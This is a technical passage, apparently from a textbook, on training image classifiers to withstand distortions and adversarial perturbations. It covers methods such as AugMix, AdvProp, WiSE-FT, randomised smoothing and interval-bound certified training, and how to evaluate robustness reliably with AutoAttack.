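Clean accuracy tends to fall as developers train a network for more stability. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, it fell further with each increase in the attack budget. Many systems face no attacker but still have to cope with camera noise, blur, fog or pictures from a different source. Training can often make a network more stable against these disturbances with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

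### Mixing several distortions

The obvious way to prepare a network for blur is to train it on blurred pictures, but a network trained like this often does no better on other distortions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore trained on random mixtures of distortions. For each training picture x, their program

1. builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating or shifting the picture, at random strengths;
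2. averages the three resulting pictures with random weights that add up to one;
3. blends this average with the original in a random proportion.

A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and the blending keeps the result close to the original. The program does all this twice, which gives two altered copies, x₁ and x₂, and minimises

AugMix loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · JS( p(x), p(x₁), p(x₂) )

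JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each of the three outputs with their mean M:

JS = ⅓ · [ KL(p(x) ‖ M) + KL(p(x₁) ‖ M) + KL(p(x₂) ‖ M) ]

Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on the three pictures. The mean is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and JS is 0.111. As in stability training, the label appears only in the first term of the loss. Unlike the KL divergence in TRADES, JS has an upper limit, so one badly damaged copy can add only a limited amount to the loss.

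Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at five strengths. They excluded every AugMix operation that overlaps with these distortions, so the test distortions were new to the network. The table gives averages over four network designs, in per cent. Its last column shows how often the network's answer differs between neighbouring frames of short videos in which a distortion slowly changes.

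| Training | Clean error | Error on distorted pictures | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 27.2 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 1.6 |

AugMix more than halved the error on distorted pictures without raising the error on clean ones. Adversarial training made answers steadier between frames, but it tripled the error on clean pictures and hardly reduced the error on distorted ones.

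Much of the gain comes from the variety that random chains provide, which alone cut a WideResNet's error on distorted pictures from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the JS term lowered the error to 14.7%, adding the mixing instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both lowered it to 11.2%.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AugMix lowered clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%, though a longer training run of 180 epochs may explain part of this. Error on distorted pictures fell from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where 100 is the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Adding pictures repainted in other artistic styles lowered it further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%, so here too accuracy eventually fell as stability improved. AugMix processes three versions of each picture, which takes about three times the computation of ordinary training but far less than adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

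### Stability training compared with data augmentation

Data augmentation, a more common method than stability training, gives a distorted picture the original's label and applies the ordinary loss. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared them on full-sized photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on undistorted pictures for 30 epochs and then continued for ten epochs with one of the two methods. For each of six distortions, they also chose a strength that they considered realistic:

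| Distortion | Measure of strength | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, on a 0–1 scale | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | quality level | 30 |
| Thumbnail resizing | side length in pixels, from 224 | 150 |
| FGSM attack | perturbation budget, on a 0–1 scale | 0.001 |
| Rotation | largest angle | 30° |
| Random cropping | largest offset in pixels | 3 |

When both training and testing used Gaussian noise, the best network trained with data augmentation did better at a standard deviation of 0.05 but worse at other strengths. Data augmentation's results also depended much more on the settings, and bad choices severely reduced accuracy on undistorted pictures. Doubling the number of epochs didn't noticeably improve its best result.

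The difference was larger when networks were tested on a distortion they had not been trained on. After data augmentation with thumbnail resizing, even the best network was nearly 10% worse on JPEG-compressed pictures than the network with no extra training. Stability training with the same distortion did no harm. Gaussian noise was the best distortion to use in stability training for all the noise-like tests, including compression. Training on noise-like distortions gave no noticeable protection against rotation or cropping.

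For rotations, Laermann and colleagues had to change the penalty. The usual one, KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), uses the network's output on the original image as the reference. This makes sense for noise, but a rotated photograph may be just as good a reference as the original. Averaging the KL divergence in both directions gave better results under rotation, although with some settings this version did worse than the baseline on undistorted pictures.

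### Attacked pictures as extra training data

Even training on attacked pictures can raise clean accuracy, if the developer aims for better recognition rather than resistance to attacks. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained ImageNet networks on the sum of the clean and the attacked loss, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, but changed the batch normalisation layers. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. It also stores running averages of these statistics for use after training. The new method, AdvProp, keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked pictures but uses the same parameters for both in all other layers. After training, the developer discards the statistics for attacked pictures.

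To see why this might matter, suppose a feature averages 0 on clean pictures and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In an evenly mixed batch, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1.41, so the layer turns a typical clean value of 0 into −0.71. With separate statistics, the layer turns the typical value for each kind of picture into 0.

The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet, partly calculated from reported differences.

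| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed loss, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

The mixed loss lowered the ResNets' accuracy when clean and attacked pictures shared statistics, but raised it when the statistics were separate. EfficientNet-B7, the largest of a more accurate family, gained accuracy even with shared statistics. Xie and colleagues suggest that strong networks learn similar internal representations for clean and attacked pictures. Separate statistics still reduced B7's error on distorted pictures, which on the AlexNet scale was 59.4 after ordinary training, 56.0 with shared statistics and 52.9 with AdvProp.

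The best attack strength depended on the size of the network. The smallest EfficientNet had 77.3% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 77.6% with AdvProp at an attack strength of 1/255, and 77.1% at 4/255. The larger B7 did best at 4/255. With the five-step attack used in these experiments, AdvProp takes about seven times the computation of ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's accuracy drops severely when it is limited to an ordinary amount of computation, and proposes a version that needs less.

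### Averaging a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate on one collection of pictures and less accurate on others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five other collections with classes from ImageNet. These include sketches, paintings and sculptures, and photographs that an older network misclassifies. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of the model before fine-tuning, θ₀, and after it, θ₁:

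θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model was better than both originals on both measures, and it takes no more computation to run than either.

The fine-tuned model started from the original, as averaging generally requires, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their parameters. Wortsman and colleagues could best explain the gain for a simpler version that fine-tunes only the last layer, where averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The original model's scores were more decisive on most of the changed pictures and the fine-tuned model's scores were more decisive on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the more accurate model in each case.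 The researchers leave open why averaging all layers works so well.

WiSE-FT also makes tuning easier. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart gave accuracies up to 8 points apart on the other collections, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet could easily choose the worse one. Trying different values of α, by contrast, requires no new training, and 0.5 was close to the best value in most experiments. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to early and late versions of a language model, to keep the early version's variety of answers and the late version's accuracy.

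### When better ordinary accuracy is enough

Fine-tuned CLIP is an exception to the common pattern that models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better under changed conditions. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and tested each on ordinary data and on data from changed conditions. They converted the accuracies to a probit scale, which expresses them in standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

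On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line, which explained 99.7% of the variation for CIFAR-10 models on a newly collected test set, 99.0% for CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Accuracy under the new conditions was often much lower, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

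A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Two classes have averages +μ and −μ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of d features, and a linear classifier has weights θ of length 1. On the probit scale, its accuracy is θ·μ/σ. Now let conditions change so that μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The accuracy becomes

α · (θ·μ)/σ + β · (θ·Δ)/σ

With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. If d = 100,000, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the second term almost vanishes, leaving a line with slope α. If α = 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% ordinary accuracy has about 91.9% accuracy under the new conditions.

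Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In detecting tumours in tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between 50% and 95% on slides from a new one. With Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases in which accuracy under changed conditions fell as ordinary accuracy rose. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same pattern by adding wrong labels to the training data. In its images of digits, colour was weakly related to the label, and even more weakly in the changed test set. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell. The same happened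 with satellite photographs, unless training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guide, but a developer still needs some test data from the conditions in which the system will work.

### More data or larger models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also examined the amount of training data, which ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures across its 36 models. The six kinds of disturbance were random colour changes, two families of masks, manipulations with objects from the COCO photo collection, and distorted and redrawn ImageNet pictures. An "attack" succeeds if the model misclassifies a picture that it previously classified correctly.

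The abstract reports that the success rate falls by 3.2% for ten times the training data and by 13.4% for ten times the model size. These are percentage points, as the fitted formula for data shows:

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Going from 1.2 million to 12 million pictures lowers the fitted rate from 36.3% to 33.2%, a relative reduction of about 9%. Going from 100 million to a billion parameters lowers it from 34.1% to 20.7%, a relative reduction of about 39%.

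Neither formula isolates a cause, because larger models usually train on more data. In a fit that included both factors, ten times the data gave only 0.46 points, while ten times the size gave 12.5. Most of the apparent benefit of data may therefore come from model size, although a fit to 36 models of such different designs can't separate the two reliably. Data quality seems to matter too. The best model, the largest DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected pictures, far fewer than some other models used.

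The researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures covered by masks. The model became more stable against masks of other shapes but not against masks in new colours, which supports AugMix's emphasis on variety.

### Why a deliberate attack is different

In the simple model above, accuracy held up because the new conditions were unrelated to the classifier. If β is three times σ, a random Δ still leaves about 91.9% accuracy, but an attacker who knows the weights can choose Δ = −θ, a change of the same size in a different direction. The second term is then −3, the total is 1.4 − 3 = −1.6, and accuracy falls to 5.5%.

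Real networks show the same gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for stability to random noise, and it had almost no accuracy under PGD attacks. Laermann and colleagues found that stability training helped against FGSM, even when the training distortion was Gaussian noise. But FGSM is a weak attack, the strength they consider realistic is about a thirtieth of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, and they warn against taking the result as evidence of general resistance to attacks. Noise can give real protection when the classifier also adds it at test time and takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, as in randomised smoothing, but ordinary training with noise doesn't include this vote.

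Resistance to attacks also does not guarantee accuracy under common distortions, as the AugMix experiments with adversarially trained networks show. A developer who expects both attacks and bad weather has to train and test for each.

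## Training for stability that can be proved

When an attack fails on a picture, that doesn't prove the network is stable there, because the attack may have missed an allowed change that alters the network's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that many published defences looked robust until someone tried a stronger attack. CA-AT is a later example, as it did far worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. Running more attacks can show that a network's robust accuracy is lower than first measured, but it can't prove that the measured figure is correct.

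A proof has to cover every allowed change at once. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right and for which a proof rules out any change of answer within the perturbation budget. It is a lower limit, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A complete verifier eventually determines whether the network is stable on any given picture, but the problem is NP-hard, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier is faster but fails to prove stability for some pictures on which the network is stable.

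Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. In *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a complete verifier had 1,000 seconds per image on adversarially trained networks and could not prove stability for any of the first ten images. One of these networks had 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 2/255, so many of its answers were probably stable. To get proofs, a developer has to train for them or change how the classifier produces its answer.

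### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any network into a new classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and outputs the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy this label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change with an l-2 norm below

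R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the attacked picture. The attack shifts the cloud by δ, and if δ is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change greatly. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, and p_A falls to

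Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers p_A from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, which is still a majority. A change of length 0.64 could lower it to 0.5. The argument uses only the two probabilities, so it applies to networks of any size and design. It also gives the largest radius that these probabilities can justify. An earlier formula by Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, gives a radius of only about 0.52 for the same example.

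Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the program abstains if the limit is one half or less. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 as percentages.

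| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

More noise raises the largest radius the method can prove, from about 0.46 at the lowest noise level to 3.8 at the highest. But it also hides more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47%. Raising the noise from 0.25 to 0.50 increases certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, so the extra noise makes sense only for larger radii.

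The network has to handle noisy pictures well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on pictures with the same level of noise. Li and colleagues instead used stability training, which enlarges the radius because a network whose predictions stay consistent under noise has a higher p_A.

Smoothing was the first certified method to work on full-sized ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 with 67% clean accuracy, and 37% at a radius of 1.0 with 57% clean accuracy. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

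These radii are measured in the l-2 norm, and they give little protection at the usual l-infinity budget. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 changes it by 1.7 in the l-2 norm, and no classifier in the table has more than 14% certified accuracy even at the smaller radius of 1.5.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher figures for the l-1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. However, it calculates the noise's effect using a linear approximation of the network, so the radius is proved only if the calculation accounts for the approximation's error.

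### Bounding every neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works directly with the l-infinity budget. For each neuron, it computes a range that contains every value the neuron can take within the budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of the centre and radius of each range:

new centre = weights · old centres + bias

new radius = absolute weights · old radii

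Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −2) and no bias, with an input of (0.5, 0.2) and a budget of 0.1. The centre of its range is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the radius is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so its value lies between −0.2 and 0.4. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the range after ReLU is from 0 to 0.4. The program repeats these steps up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the program has proved the answer stable.

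The range is exact for this neuron, but combining neurons makes the ranges too wide. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights, and the next layer subtracts its output from the first neuron's. The true difference is always 0, but the interval calculation gives −0.4 to 0.4 because it treats the two outputs as independent. Mao and colleagues note that this error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

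For training, the program computes the cross-entropy loss at the worst values in the final ranges. The true worst-case loss is at least the attacked loss used in adversarial training and at most this bounded loss. Lowering the bounded loss therefore gives a guarantee, but it also penalises networks for variation that cannot occur. In the example with two neurons, training would shrink the weights although the output is already perfectly stable. A network whose accuracy depends on effects that cancel in this way has a high bounded loss, even if no attack could change its answers.

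Interval training greatly reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured 67.49% after interval training, compared with 91.27% for the same network after ordinary training. Training with tighter bounds often gives worse results because the resulting loss is less smooth and harder to minimise.

### Mixing the attacked and the bounded loss

Since one loss is too low and the other too high, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, average them:

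MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · attacked loss + α · bounded loss

At α = 0, MTL-IBP is adversarial training, which produces networks that are hard to verify. At α = 1, it is pure interval training. The researchers also tried Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the losses. If the attacked loss is 0.5, the bounded loss is 5 and α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives 2.75 and Exp-IBP gives 1.58. An older method, SABR, moves between the same extremes by computing interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked picture. With careful tuning, all these methods performed similarly, so De Palma and colleagues argue that being able to cover the whole range matters more than the exact formula.

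Clean accuracy falls steadily as α rises, but certified accuracy can rise and then fall. If α is too low, the verifier can't prove that some answers are stable, even though they may well be. If α is too high, the network misclassifies too many images. On CIFAR-10, the best values for MTL-IBP were around 0.5 at a budget of 8/255 and between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255.

The verifier used after training explains much of this difference. A complete verifier can split a ReLU whose input range includes zero into two cases, one negative and one positive, and bound each separately. It repeats this until it has a proof, finds a successful attack or runs out of time. When the perturbation budget is small, splitting recovers much of the precision that interval bounds lose, so training needs only a small contribution from the bounded loss.

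Bringing the mixture as close as possible to the true worst-case loss is a poor way to choose α. De Palma and colleagues tested this on validation pictures, using a long verifier run to estimate the worst-case loss. The mixture that produced the best networks was above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

### Results with and without proof

For the CTBench benchmark, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each method. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. "Attacked" means accuracy under strong attacks, and EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training.

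| Training | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 2/255: attacked | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified | 8/255: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| Adversarial, EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |
| Interval bounds only | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
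| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of PGD training at 2/255 and 24 points lower at 8/255, but its true robust accuracy is known to within 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.6 points at 8/255. The newer methods improve both clean and certified accuracy over interval training at 2/255. At 8/255 they mostly improve clean accuracy, and certified accuracy hardly changes.

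De Palma and colleagues list a better result at 8/255 for SortNet, a network designed for stability in the l-infinity norm, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, whose stability is not proved, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is also much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, so the lack of a proof explains only part of the difference.

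Training for provable stability lowers clean accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, one method in CTBench reached 99.16% clean and 98.52% certified accuracy, while ordinary training reached 99.50% clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet at a budget of only 1/255, MTL-IBP reached 35.97% clean and 27.73% certified accuracy, while PGD training reached 46.78% clean accuracy and 33.16% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at the same budget of 1/255, Exp-IBP reached 22.73% clean and 13.30% certified accuracy.

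Most of these figures describe one setting per method, which can hide better trade-offs. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, automatically searched many settings of each method and compared the resulting Pareto fronts. They found settings that dominate published results, and report a new state of the art. They also found that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets, because earlier methods had been poorly tuned. SABR was generally better for prioritizing clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP for prioritizing certified accuracy.

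### Limiting how fast the output can change

A known Lipschitz constant gives a proof of stability without sampling or interval bounds. With two classes, the network's answer is the sign of a score f(x). If the Lipschitz constant is L, changing the input by a distance r moves the score by at most L · r, so the answer cannot change while r is below |f(x)|/L. With L = 1 and a score of 0.8, the answer is stable within a radius of 0.8. With more classes, the gap between the two highest scores replaces |f(x)|, and the constant is slightly different. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this proof takes only one run of the network.

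Nearly every standard network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to find this constant and to make the radii large enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, but usually a very high one. If each of ten layers can double a change, the limit is 2^10 = 1,024, and the radius proved by a score of 5 is only about 0.005.

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) build networks from layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and the activation function sorts values in pairs. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

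Such a limit restricts how steeply the scores change, but the decision boundary can still have any shape. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing the scores of a network with constant L by L gives a network with constant 1. The highest score stays the highest, so every answer stays the same. To illustrate, they trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels.

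Dividing the scores by L does not enlarge the provable radius, however, because it shrinks the scores and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. The argument shows that an accurate network with constant 1 exists, but its provable radii may be very small. Among the most accurate classifiers, the one with the largest provable radii has a score equal to the input's distance from the decision boundary. Nobody can construct this classifier directly, because that requires knowing the best possible boundary.

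What a limited network learns depends strongly on the loss. With labels y of +1 and −1, Béthune and colleagues use cross-entropy with a temperature τ:

loss = log( 1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x)) )

The choice of τ matters more for a network with constant 1 than for an ordinary network, which can lower this loss by making all its scores larger. At τ = 1, a picture classified correctly with a score of 1 affects training about half as strongly as one misclassified by 0.1 (the slopes are 0.27 and 0.52). Much of the training then goes into enlarging the radii of pictures that are already classified correctly. At τ = 100, a picture classified correctly by just 0.1 has about 1/22,000 of the influence of the misclassified one, so training concentrates on correcting mistakes.

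High values of the temperature τ thus favour accuracy, and low values favour large radii. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified examples. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even if the two classes do not overlap. They attribute part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy to the usual default of τ = 1. With τ or a similar setting tuned well, a small network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, though probably with small radii.

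Training large networks this way was also difficult for a long time. Mao and colleagues limited CTBench to the l-infinity norm because they knew of no deterministic training method that scaled for other norms. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since trained networks of one to two billion parameters, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, on ImageNet. They report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz-limited networks at a budget of 1, and the best clean and certified results for such networks on CIFAR-10.

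### When a proof is worth its price

Average accuracy alone rarely justifies choosing a network with provable guarantees. At 2/255, CTBench reports 72.41% accuracy under attack for the PGD-trained network and a guaranteed 64.41% for MTL-IBP. If attackers alter every input, the MTL-IBP guarantee is better only if some untried attack would lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack by more than 8 points. If they alter half the inputs, that attack would have to lower it by about 18 points, because the PGD-trained network is also more accurate on clean images.

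The case for certified training is stronger when a single successful attack would do serious harm and the system can act on each certificate. A verifier can check whether an answer is stable without knowing the true label. If the certificate around an altered picture covers the whole budget, the original picture must get the same answer, since it lies within that budget. The system can accept such answers and pass the rest to a person. With MTL-IBP at 2/255, it would pass on at most 36% of clean inputs.

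This use requires fast certificates. A Lipschitz-limited network produces a certificate with every answer. Smoothing took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, and a complete verifier may need many minutes. These slower methods suit checks before release, or systems that can tolerate a delay.

A certificate also doesn't correct wrong answers, and it covers only the stated norm and budget. If the budget is large enough to change what a picture shows, as in the MNIST tests of Tramèr and colleagues, even a certified answer can become wrong. Once human labelling has confirmed that changes within the budget don't alter what the pictures show, developers can train one small network adversarially and another with MTL-IBP, then compare their clean accuracy. If MTL-IBP loses only a fraction of a point, as on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the proof is worth using even where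 attacks are unlikely.

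## Measuring what was gained and what it cost

A developer who has trained a robust network needs to measure both the robust accuracy gained and the clean accuracy lost. Mistakes in either measurement usually make the network look better than it is. Testing with a weak attack overstates robust accuracy, and without an ordinary network for comparison, the developer can't tell how much clean accuracy was lost.

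The tests are best done in this order:

1. Train an ordinary network with the same design, data and number of epochs, or find a published accuracy for one.
2. During robust training, measure accuracy under PGD on validation pictures after every epoch, and keep the version from the best epoch.
3. Attack that version with a method that uses no gradients. If this fools the network on many more pictures than PGD does, the PGD figure is false and the training needs fixing.
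4. Measure the clean accuracy of both networks on the test set, and their robust accuracy with AutoAttack.
5. If the network contains random steps, rounding, a filter or a second model, adapt the attack to these parts and run it again.
6. Calculate the accuracy cost and the share of attacked inputs at which the robust network becomes the better choice.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Most early papers tested their defences with PGD, using a step size that the researchers chose themselves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss tends to level off before reaching its maximum when the step size is fixed, and that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish.

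For example, a two-class network that scores the correct class 2 points above the other gives it a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10^−87. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network now looks robust, although it is exactly as easy to fool as before.

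Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings, so that testers have nothing to tune:

- APGD-CE takes 100 PGD steps on the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size. The first steps are twice as long as the budget. After 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and more often after that, it checks its progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far.
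- APGD-T works in the same way with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, that is all of them.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, again for nine classes.
- Square uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

The loss in APGD-T is a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the network's scores:

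DLR = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so scaling up the scores does not make the gradient used by this attack vanish.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows some of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results at the usual budget. The last three rows show other published defences.

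| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Defence A (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Defence B (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
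| Defence C (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

For the first two defences, the attacks give roughly the same results, and the original figures were about three points too high. Defence A has the vanishing gradient described above, so APGD-CE has almost no effect on it. FAB fails completely on defence B, where Square is the most effective single attack. Defence C seems almost unaffected by APGD-CE but has no robustness.

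Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight of those. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. For networks that add randomness to their answers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each step of the attack. Accuracy then fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine cases.

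RobustBench restricts entry to its leaderboard to keep out defences that only obstruct gradients. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and later work supports their caution. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, Talluri (2026) cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Talluri also describes defences that clean each picture with a diffusion model and whose robustness collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

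### Recognising false robustness

Researchers call it gradient masking when a network resists gradient attacks only because its gradients are useless. A developer need not intend this. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that ordinary TRADES training sometimes causes it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times with a trade-off weight of 3, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs ended like this:

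| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network is more accurate on clean pictures and under PGD, so a developer who looked only at those two figures would choose it. But under AutoAttack it is only about half as accurate as the other network. Square reveals the problem because it does more damage than PGD. It doesn't use gradients, so it has less information than PGD and should normally do less damage.

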